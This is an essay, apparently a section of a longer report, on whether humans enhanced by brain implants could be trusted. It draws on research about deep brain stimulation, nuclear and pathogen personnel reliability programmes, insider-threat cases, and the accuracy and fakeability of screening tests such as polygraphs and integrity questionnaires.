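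The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that when Nicole Mead and her colleagues gave people power, those who wanted it most felt more entitled. The researchers inferred who wanted power from testosterone levels, which are a rather indirect guide. If the result is right, merging would make the wrong volunteers even worse.

Whether anyone is watching may matter as much as character. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers and found no overall effect of temporary power on helping others. But in the few experiments where other people could see what participants did, power made them considerably more helpful. When nobody could see, power seemed to make them less helpful, though that difference could be due to chance. The paper's appendix appears to contain errors, with some effects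 outside their own margins of error, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, and it is a concern if enhancement makes people's actions harder to see.

### What deep brain stimulation does to character

Power doesn't rewire the brain, but a merging device would send signals into it. Deep brain stimulation is the best evidence on how that might affect someone's character. In Parkinson's patients, surgeons often put the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps people hold back from acting while they make up their minds. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Michael Frank and colleagues asked such patients to choose between symbols that were rewarded at different rates. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. The patients did this with their stimulators off, but rushed with them on.

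Serious changes of character seem to be uncommon. Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed reports on 1,398 patients in 2006 and found mania, or a milder form of it, recorded in about 4% and a change of personality in fewer than 0.5%. But most of those reports focused on movement and could easily have missed subtle changes. When Catharina Lewis and colleagues asked directly, in a small German study from 2015, 22% of patients said that their personality had changed, and 44% of carers said the patient's had. The carers may have been mistaken or worn out, but it's also possible that half the patients who had changed didn't notice.

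It is also unclear how much of this the device causes. Parkinson's itself affects mood and motivation, and some of the drugs for it can make people impulsive. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping in 17% of patients taking one common type of drug and in 7% of those not taking it. Stimulation often lets doctors reduce the dose. In a randomised trial of 251 patients, Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2018) found that such behaviour decreased over two years in patients with stimulators and increased in those treated with drugs alone. So stimulation may make patients less impulsive on average, even if it makes a few much more impulsive.

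Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed the NeuroVista patients, argued with two colleagues in a 2018 paper, *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, that ethicists had built a large literature on very few cases. This is a fair criticism of claims about how often personality changes, but some individual cases are hard to dismiss. One Dutch man, treated with deep brain stimulation (DBS) for obsessive-compulsive disorder, suddenly wanted to listen only to Johnny Cash. Whenever his stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nothing else in his life changed on that schedule, so the device was almost certainly responsible.

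A love of Johnny Cash is harmless. These patients also had electrodes in deep structures closely involved in motivation, whereas an enhancement implant might stay in the cortex. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says he thinks the risk of "value drift", where a mind comes to care about different things, is much higher for a computer simulation of a brain than for methods that start with a living one. A person with an implant would keep the parts of the brain that their motives came from.

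But he also doubts that brain-computer interfaces would make anyone much better at solving hard problems. He thinks linking areas within one brain would probably take more than a million connections to produce a major improvement, and current implants have fewer than ten thousand. Nobody knows what connections on that scale would do to someone's character, so a small implant's good safety record would be weak evidence that a large one is safe.

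### A toddler with adult strength

People could become dangerous even if their values didn't change. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. He says this would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, which would limit the damage. He suggests that engineers might do something similar to adults by raising their IQ a lot without making them any wiser, because IQ is fairly easy to measure, wisdom isn't, and it is hard to increase what you can't measure. He also worries that the cleverest people could become overconfident about when they may break rules, and that they might turn against society if other people persecuted them.

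The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because an enhanced adult would already have decades of practice at self-control. Intelligence and patience also tend to go together, though weakly. In a 2008 review of 24 studies, Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and preferring larger rewards later to smaller ones now. This suggests that the two don't usually conflict, though it doesn't show that raising someone's intelligence would make them more patient.

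In another respect the comparison is too mild, because even a very strong toddler would be surrounded by adults who knew better. An enhanced person could also do more harm than before even if their judgement improved. Suppose someone makes 1,000 important decisions a year and gets 20 of them (2%) badly wrong. If an implant halved their error rate but let them make 10,000 decisions a year, they would make 100 serious mistakes, and they might correctly believe that their judgement had never been better.

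### Can people guard their own values?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe their own minds in a way that AI developers can't observe an AI's, and that someone who understood their own motives better could keep those motives from drifting. An enhancement that improved self-understanding along with intelligence would then make values more stable. To allow this, the device would regularly translate its processing back into ordinary brain activity so that the person could follow what it was doing.

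The essay admits that most people are bad at keeping their values stable when they gain power, but says most have never seriously tried. It also admits nobody yet knows which kind of device would greatly improve thinking while leaving people able to observe it.

Understanding a problem doesn't always help people resist it, either. The essay mentions a woman who kept pressing the button of her brain stimulator because it gave her erotic pleasure. Russell Portenoy and colleagues described what seems to be the same case in 1986. She had the electrode for chronic pain, and at her worst she used it all day, neglecting her family and getting a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She knew what was happening and begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, but then demanded it back.

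The essay reasonably replies that most failures like this are crippling. A person who spends all day pressing a button isn't going to seize power. But the essay accepts that some changes, such as caring less about outsiders, could leave a person fully capable. Such a person could still keep promises to friends and do excellent work, and might notice the change but not want to reverse it.

### Who decides whether to continue?

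The person who agreed to the enhancement may therefore be quite different from the person who later decides whether to keep it. Doctors have already faced a version of this problem. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With it off, he could think clearly but couldn't leave his bed. No treatment solved both problems, so his doctors turned the stimulator off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

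His doctors knew when to ask him, because he was competent to decide only with the stimulator off. After an enhancement, both versions of a person might be competent, and the enhanced one would probably do better on any test of competence. The enhanced person might say that they now understood more, and they could be right, as many people are who say the same after their views change at university. But a device that changed someone's values could also change their opinion of the new values, so their approval would be weak evidence that the result was good.

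Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, raises the related problem of whether a choice still belongs to the person if a machine did part of the deciding. He assumes that whatever makes consent valid has to happen in the person's own brain. The brain can exchange only as much information with the machine as it can process, so a more powerful machine doesn't let anyone consent to more than their brain can follow. His assumption looks too strict, since patients validly consent to operations they couldn't perform or fully explain. But unlike a patient advised by a surgeon, a merged person might not know which opinions came from the AI. Kitamura's model doesn't help with changes of personality, because it sets the machine's risk to identity at zero.

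One possible answer is for people to commit themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Before the operation, a volunteer could name three friends and agree that the device would be turned off for a month if all three thought the volunteer had become cruel or reckless. The carers' experience in the German study suggests that friends might notice things the volunteer didn't. Turning the device off would also let the unenhanced person review what the enhanced one had done, provided that the brain returned to something like its earlier state.

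The enhanced person might well object when the time came. They would be a competent adult, and the friends would be taking away part of their mind on the authority of someone who, in their view, had understood less. The objection wouldn't prove that they had changed for the worse. Rita Leggett was happy with her implant too, and a decent person might dread losing abilities they had come to think of as their own.

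## How are people vetted for work with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens?

In a personnel reliability programme, government officials screen people before letting them work with nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. They keep checking on them for as long as they do that work, because someone who was trustworthy last year may no longer be. The American programmes are the closest working precedent for vetting enhanced people. Officials remove many people from this work for drug use, drinking and erratic behaviour, but they have also missed serious warnings. Much of the safety comes from limits on what any one person can do alone, and those limits would be hard to apply to someone's own mind.

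### Getting certified

The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers soldiers, civilians and contractors who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Its manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022), distinguishes two kinds of position. People in "critical" positions, such as missile crews and bomber pilots, could help launch a weapon or know enough to tamper with one unnoticed. People in "controlled" positions, such as guards and crane operators, can get near a weapon but lack that knowledge. Cooks and clerks who never get near a weapon aren't in the programme. Commanders must keep the number of positions to a minimum and review it every year.

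A candidate first needs a security clearance, normally based on an investigation completed within the past five years. Medical staff trained for the programme then read the candidate's health records, including any mental health records, and arrange a consultation if something looks wrong. The candidate also takes a drug test, but the manual doesn't require a routine personality test.

Doctors advise, but a certifying official makes the decision. This is someone in charge of nuclear work who sees the staff often enough to judge them and has already been through the same screening. The official reads the candidate's personnel file and interviews them in person. The manual lists many possible concerns, from dishonesty and debt to "unexplained affluence", but says the decision comes down to "an overall common sense judgment".

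### Staying certified

The official has to keep observing certified people, both on and off duty. These people agree to let officials look at their medical, police and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might make them unreliable. For example, a guard who starts taking a strong painkiller should report it, and so should a friend who notices him drinking. People in some command-and-control jobs also face random lie-detector tests, whose accuracy is disputed.

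An official who is worried about someone can suspend them for three months, and extend this to a year, without accusing them of anything. To decertify someone, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. The decertification goes on the person's permanent record. Selling drugs leads to automatic decertification, and so does the official's own "loss of confidence" in someone's reliability, so the official doesn't have to prove misconduct. People can return if the problem has gone away, though someone removed for an alcohol disorder must first complete treatment and a year of aftercare.

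### Bomb builders and microbiologists

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the weapons, runs a stricter programme. Its regulation, *Human Reliability Program* (2004, since revised), limits certification to a year at most. To renew it, a worker needs a favourable review from a supervisor, a medical assessment, an interview with a psychologist and a check of their security file. They also take a psychological test at the start and every third year. Workers are randomly tested for drugs and alcohol at least once a year, and anyone who doesn't appear within two hours of being notified counts as having refused. After five days of sick leave, a worker must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties.

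The two departments have different rules on LSD. The Pentagon permanently excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, while the Energy Department will consider someone who has gone five years without using one or having a flashback. Someone who took LSD once at 20 could therefore be allowed to help build a warhead at 40 but not to guard one for the Pentagon. At least one of these rules is probably based more on caution than on a measured risk.

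An Energy Department worker who loses certification can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. But the worker has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that there are extraordinary circumstances. The judge ignores any evidence that the worker has reformed since, and any doubt counts against the worker. The department accepts that it will remove some reliable people by mistake in order to keep fewer unreliable ones. That tradeoff is easier to justify because the worker loses only a particular kind of work, and a temporary removal isn't in itself a reason to cut their pay.

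In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made these regulations, along with many unrelated rules, expire after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew this on 9 July after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but left an identical proposal pending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes less frequent drug testing for most employees at civilian nuclear sites.

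American laboratories follow looser rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called Tier 1 agents, which include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The FBI first checks whether the law bars an applicant from access, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. The laboratory must then assess the person's suitability, monitor them afterwards, and give staff a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or others. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* leaves each laboratory to design its own scheme. Inspectors check at a minimum that a formal description of the scheme exists and that the staff involved have enrolled and been trained, according to the program's *FAQ*. Inspectors would find it much harder to check whether staff would report a colleague.

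But the pathogen rules include a good idea that the nuclear rules mostly lack. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to let scientists give up their access for a while, for example during a long illness, without the laboratory having to tell the government. People are more likely to admit a problem if it won't damage their careers.

### Checking 3.6 million people by computer

Far more people hold security clearances than work with weapons or pathogens. Investigators used to recheck clearance holders every five or ten years, so someone could go bankrupt or commit a crime soon after one check and keep their access for years. In 2021 the Pentagon said it had enrolled all its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders in continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator to anything new.

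Checking databases this way finds an arrest much sooner, but it only finds things that leave a record. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had been posting secret documents online. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had known of up to four suspicious incidents and hadn't reported everything they knew. Superiors had seen him taking notes on classified material, which no database would have recorded.

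### How many people do these programmes remove?

The physician Herbert Abrams obtained the PRP's annual figures and reported them in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). In 1975 the Pentagon decertified 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the programme, or 4.3%. By 1990 the programme had shrunk to 66,510 people, of whom the Pentagon decertified 1,900, or 2.9%. From 1975 to 1990 it decertified about 66,000 people in total, an average of 4% a year. The table gives the reasons.

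| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

A falling decertification rate could mean that people had become more reliable or that officials had become less strict. Abrams thinks the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy introduced in 1981, since decertifications for drug abuse fell sharply while those for alcohol rose. But people also adapt to tests. The economist Lloyd Dumas points out that the military had no cheap urine test for LSD. In *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (2001), he says that the campaign against drugs reduced overall use but may have increased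 the use of hallucinogens, which were harder to detect.

The 1990 figure doesn't show that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, as Abrams concluded. Someone who smoked marijuana at a party isn't necessarily unstable. The 1,900 are also people whom officials removed over a year. If each had a problem for six months before anyone noticed, about 950 would have been at work at any one time; if it took three years, about 5,700 would. Neither number includes people who were never caught.

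Some people certified under the PRP were dangerous. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, 1,024 people were certified. In January 1989 one of them, an 18-year-old marine named Patrick Jelly, shot himself in a guard tower. He had been talking about suicide for weeks and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who helped operate a submarine's missile systems, murdered two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. People around him knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

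These programmes are mainly meant to screen out people who can't be relied on to follow rules. The Energy Department defines reliability as the "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". An officer who wanted to control other people might still have a perfect record if they were sober, punctual and patient.

Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record* that despite many accidents and close calls, there has never been an unauthorised launch or an accidental nuclear detonation anywhere. This record doesn't show how much vetting contributed, because locks, codes and guards may be the main reason for it.

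### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 34 nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. They had cheated on monthly knowledge tests or had known about the cheating and said nothing. Common Dreams (2014) reported that investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into drug use by launch officers. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. It later removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

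The officers were mostly competent, and many could probably have reached the 90% pass mark without cheating. But commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so officers felt they needed 100% and sent each other the answers.

These officers had all passed the PRP's screening, and they had a duty to report one another. That duty is useful when one person misbehaves and his colleagues disapprove, but nearly useless when half of them are doing the same thing and the others would have to ruin their friends' careers by reporting it. A close community of enhanced people might have the same problem if they were all hiding the same side effect.

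### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, as the culprit. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped with the investigation. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

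A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reviewed Ivins's mental health records with a judge's permission. Its report, released in 2011, describes his decades-long obsession with a college sorority, whose houses he broke into. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and that the Army could have learned enough of this history from his medical records if anyone had followed up.

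The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators had used rare mutations to link the spores in the letters to a flask that he kept. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with that link, but that science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Other people had access to anthrax from the flask. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues still doubt that he could have made the powder without anyone noticing.

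The panel's criticism of the Army doesn't depend on his guilt, since a plan to poison someone is reason enough to keep a person away from anthrax. But the panel already knew the FBI suspected him when it read his file. To know how useful such warnings are, we would also need to know how many scientists with equally disturbing files never hurt anyone. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom officials publicly called a "person of interest". The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

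### Why organisations miss the warnings

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that organisations tend to assume dangerous insiders are a problem for other organisations, and that anyone who has passed a background check is safe. When colleagues notice something strange, they often explain it away or keep quiet out of loyalty. Sometimes several departments each know some of the relevant facts, but nobody combines them.

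One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism, yet his superiors gave him good evaluations and promoted him. Dumas describes a related problem in hierarchies, where subordinates leave bad news out of their reports, so the people at the top get too favorable a picture. He says this gets worse when more is at stake.

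A company whose value depended on its first enhanced users would have especially strong reasons to explain away their strange behaviour. The users' colleagues might also assume that people so clever must have good reasons for acting oddly.

### Two keys

Because screening fails, the military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in a launch centre must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, a crew in another launch centre must also turn its keys. The officers also need codes from their superiors.

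Suppose that one in a thousand of the 66,510 people in the programme in 1990 had been willing to misuse a weapon. There would have been about 67 such people. But if commanders had paired everyone at random, the chance that a particular pair contained two of them would have been about one in a million, and the chance of even one such pair in the whole force would have been about 3%.

This protection depends on the pairs being random. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, who had arranged to be on duty together, shot her dead. Bunn and Sagan warn organisations not to assume that insiders won't conspire. As a small precaution, the Pentagon doesn't pair two people who have only interim certification, which it grants before an investigation is finished.

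Other rules limit access further. The US health department's guidance, *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs*, counts someone as having access to a pathogen if they could pick it up, whether or not that is part of their job. Before adding a position to its reliability programme, the Energy Department must consider whether a lock or a change in procedure would remove the need to trust the person in that position. If so, it must adopt that measure where practicable.

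### What if the hazard is a person's own mind?

People could be screened before the operation much as they are now, though a good record might be a weaker guide to how they would behave afterwards. They could also be monitored, and an implant's recordings might help. But a certifying official relies on understanding a missile crew's job to judge the crew, and might not understand an enhanced person's work.

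The limits on access would be harder to keep. A launch officer has power over a missile only during a shift in a particular room, whereas an enhanced person would take their abilities to work, to the bank and into politics. Two people cannot share control of one person's thoughts, so shared control would have to apply to what enhanced people did with them, such as running a laboratory or a data centre.

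A decertified nuclear officer can no longer launch anything. Turning off an enhanced person's device, if that could be done safely, would undo less, because the person would keep the money, allies and inventions they had acquired while it was on.

Losing certification would also harm an enhanced person much more than a missile officer, who can usually move to another job. The enhanced person might lose the ability to do any work they cared about, so they would have a much stronger reason to hide a problem, and a kind reviewer would have a much stronger reason to give them another chance. If reviewers withdrew certification from enhanced people at the PRP's historical rate of 4% a year, 40 of the first thousand would lose their abilities in the first year, and about a third within ten years.

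## Could tests tell which candidates would abuse enhancement?

Rejecting a candidate before the operation is much kinder than removing their abilities afterwards, and it would also be safer if a test could identify the people who would use an enhancement to cheat, harm or control others. A fairly good test would help someone choosing ten people from a large pool, but would probably still let several abusers into a first cohort of a thousand. The tests psychologists have studied are weaker than that, and people can fake many of them.

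### Twenty abusers in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an enhancement and 20 of them would abuse it. Suppose also that a test flags 80% of those who would abuse it (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of those who wouldn't (its specificity).

The test flags 16 of the 20 abusers and a fifth of the 980 harmless people, which is 196. Only about one in thirteen of the 212 people flagged would have abused an enhancement. The other 196 are false positives, or people wrongly flagged. There are so many because the base rate, the share of candidates who would abuse an enhancement, is only 2%. If half the candidates were abusers, 80% of the people flagged by the same test would be abusers.

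The remaining 788 people pass, including four abusers. If the organisers pick ten of them at random, the chance of including an abuser is about 5%, compared with 18% without the test. If they pick a hundred, the chance is about 42%, compared with 88%. With a larger pool and the same proportions, a cohort of a thousand would include about five abusers instead of 20. That reduction is worth having. But if a single abuser could do enormous damage, the organisers would want a cohort with none, and the chance of that would be under 1%.

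How the organisers recruit matters as much as the test. In the earlier example of a cohort chosen for keenness, about 9% were extremely domineering. A test that is 80% accurate for that trait would reduce the share to about 2.4%, which is roughly the share in a cohort drawn by lottery from the whole population without any test.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

The same arithmetic applied when the US Energy Department looked for spies in its nuclear weapons laboratories. The department used polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, so an examiner can judge whether they are lying. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee of scientists reviewed the evidence on polygraphs.

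The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can decide how suspicious someone has to look to fail, and the table shows the results at a strict setting and a lenient one.

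| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The strict setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it finds. The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify about 99.9% correctly.

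An index of 0.90 was also generous. A National Research Council committee found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, and thought actual accuracy was almost certainly lower. The invented 80% test would score about 0.88. Most of the studies used mock crimes, in which volunteers lie about one recent event, but screening questions are much vaguer. A person who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know whether a careless remark years ago counts, and may worry about it while telling the truth. There is also evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups can show the same bodily responses as liars.

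Doctors also screen for some fairly rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a worrying result with a more accurate test. The committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph, so it advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. The Energy Department later reduced its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

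Giving everyone a second, different test could help, but only if it caught abusers the first one missed. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests, but found no serious research on doing so. In the example of 1,000 candidates, a second 80% test that made its mistakes independently of the first would stop about three of the four remaining abusers. Ten people picked from those who passed both tests would then include an abuser only about 1% of the time. But the four may have passed the first test because they are good liars. If they fooled the second as well, it would reject another 157 harmless people and no abusers, so the share of abusers among those left would rise slightly.

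The committee did think polygraphs could deter some spies from applying and get others to confess, because people believe the tests work. An enhancement programme might benefit in the same way, although a very confident candidate might expect to beat the test. The committee also warned that believing in the polygraph can make an organisation relax its other precautions. A company whose users had all passed a polygraph might watch them less closely.

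### Questionnaires and interviews

Employers often use integrity tests, which ask applicants about their attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, and sometimes about their own past misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies of how well the tests predict behaviour. Scores correlated at 0.32 with misconduct at work. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the data came from employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

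People who admit to bad attitudes on one questionnaire will presumably admit to stealing on another, which would inflate the highest figure. Records and colleagues miss a lot of misconduct, which would lower the other two. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Who did the research also seems to matter, since the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in everyone else's.

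Other questionnaires measure the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (callousness, lack of guilt and often impulsiveness). In *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying*, Sui, Malik and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies and found correlations with bullying of 0.53 for psychopathy, 0.40 for narcissism and 0.35 for Machiavellianism. The results varied enormously between studies. Many of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't show that a questionnaire would have predicted who became a bully.

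A much larger review, *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025), combined 166 samples totaling nearly 50,000 people and also linked psychopathy to misconduct. The link was mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive and antisocial, than for primary psychopathy, which is colder and more manipulative. This is a problem for choosing candidates for enhancement, because *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people who are cruel, manipulative and free of guilt are probably more dangerous if they can also control their impulses. They can plan for years, and they rarely commit the crimes that would bring them to a psychologist's attention.

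Structured interviews do better at predicting ordinary job performance. Every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the average correlation with performance at 0.42, the highest of any method they compared. In most settings it falls between 0.18 and 0.66. The average was 0.31 for integrity tests, with a low end of 0.05, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. So if the official who certifies a missile guard relies on an ordinary conversation, that conversation probably adds little to the guard's file.

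All these figures are for job performance, though, which isn't the same as trustworthiness.

To compare these figures with the invented 80% test, suppose the tendency to abuse an enhancement follows a bell curve and the 2% of candidates with the strongest tendency would act on it. The organisers again reject the 212 of 1,000 candidates who look worst, then pick at random from the rest. The table shows the outcome at different correlations between test scores and this tendency.

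| Correlation | Abusers rejected, out of 20 | Chance that ten people include an abuser | Chance that a hundred do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 18% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.32 | 10 | 12% | 75% |
| 0.42 | 12 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 5% | 42% |

The 80% test therefore needs a correlation of about 0.6, four times the figure for integrity tests and employers' records. With a correlation of 0.15, the organisers would turn away more than 200 people and barely change the odds. A test this good is conceivable, since Sackett and colleagues found that combining several methods can bring the correlation with job performance to around 0.6. But they had decades of data on ordinary jobs.

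### Can candidates fake the results?

The bullying surveys mostly asked employees who had little to gain by lying, whereas a candidate for enhancement would have a great deal to gain. Researchers study such faking by asking people to answer a questionnaire honestly and then again as if they wanted to make a good impression. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?*, a review of these experiments, found that psychopathy scores fell significantly when people faked. The results for narcissism and Machiavellianism were inconsistent, and some scores rose. One explanation is that people don't see every dark trait as a fault, which fits the headline of PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*.

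Asking other people about the candidate may not help much. In *Faking good and bad on self‐reports versus informant‐reports of Dark Triad personality*, Walker and MacCann had participants rate either themselves or an imagined friend. When participants tried to make the person look good, the largest fall in a Dark Triad score was 1.22 standard deviations in self-ratings and 1.35 in ratings of the friend. A fall of 1.22 would take someone from the 89th percentile to the average. Althaus and Baumann still think reports from former colleagues are harder to manipulate than a candidate's own answers. That seems right only if an investigator, rather than the candidate, chooses the colleagues.

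Psychologists have tried to design questionnaires that people can't fake. One approach makes people choose between statements that sound about equally attractive, such as "I finish what I start" and "I get on with everyone". *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, a review of such tests for personality in general, found that high stakes inflated scores by only 0.06, a tiny effect. But *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* tested the format on unpleasant traits and found that it didn't reduce faking, perhaps because it is hard to write a callous statement that sounds as good as the alternative.

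Another approach is to hide the test's purpose. The conditional reasoning test of aggression looks like a logic test, but some of its answers appeal mainly to people who think retaliation is justified. Early studies found a correlation of 0.44 between scores and misconduct. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* used more than twice as much data and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.10 for the version on sale.

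Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, conclude that faking makes personality tests less accurate but that the tests still predict something. Some people, however, fake better than others. In *How Emotional Intelligence Might Get You the Job*, 129 students answered a questionnaire honestly and then as if applying to be a lawyer or a file clerk. Those with higher emotional intelligence were better at producing the profile each job seemed to need. A gifted manipulator might therefore easily pass a test that an averagely dishonest person would fail.

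Unless the organisers are confident that nobody can fake the 80% test, they should use it to remove the worst candidates and then choose among the rest by lot. If they took the 100 candidates with the best scores out of 1,000, someone who could fake a perfect score would be certain to get in. In a lottery for the same 100 places among the 788 who passed, that person would have a 13% chance. But if nobody cheated and the scores followed bell curves, the lottery would be riskier, with a 42% chance of admitting at least one abuser, compared with about 3% for taking the best 100.

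Screening is therefore most useful for a small first group, when there are plenty of candidates and a rejected person loses little by waiting. It becomes less useful as the group grows, and harder to justify if the people it wrongly rejects fall behind at work or get a reputation for being dangerous.

### Nobody to test the test on

Psychologists validate an integrity test by comparing people's scores with what they later do. They can't do this for enhancement because nobody has been enhanced. One of the most accurate methods in Sackett and colleagues' comparison scores applicants on their life history. It favors the answers that went with good performance among earlier employees. Its correlation with job performance averages 0.38 and rarely falls below 0.26. But without earlier enhanced people, psychologists couldn't work out which answers predict abuse.

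The first cohort wouldn't provide enough cases either. Suppose a thousand people received enhancements without screening, and 20 abused them. If a test taken beforehand had flagged 16 of the 20, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even this range assumes that investigators found every abuser and that the organisers enhanced people who had failed the test. If the organisers had used the test to reject those people, nobody would learn what they would have done.

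Researchers could study people who abused other kinds of power instead, such as corrupt officials or violent police officers. But they could study only the ones who got caught. Althaus and Baumann make the same point about research on psychopaths, much of which uses prisoners.

A candidate might also pass honestly. Someone who has never had much power may believe they would use it well, so even a perfect lie detector would detect no lie. The device could also later change what they want.

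Repeating the test after the operation would catch such a change in an ordinary person, but an enhanced person might work out what each question was for, remember their previous answers exactly and predict how the examiner would interpret a hesitation. They could also coach the next group of candidates. A good result would therefore be weaker evidence after the operation than before it, while a bad result would be stronger evidence, because the person had failed to hide the change despite their greater ability.

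### Reading honesty from the brain

If people can fake their answers, an examiner might measure their brain activity instead. Althaus and Baumann suggest using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, or fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Either might show that someone felt pleasure, or no distress, at seeing another person in pain. They say this would probably take substantial scientific progress, and that they haven't investigated it in detail.

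As early as 2005, Center for Inquiry (2005) reported that some measures of brain activity looked promising for detecting lies because the responses are fast and automatic, which should make them harder to fake. But two years earlier, the National Research Council had found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph and that none looked likely to replace it for screening soon.

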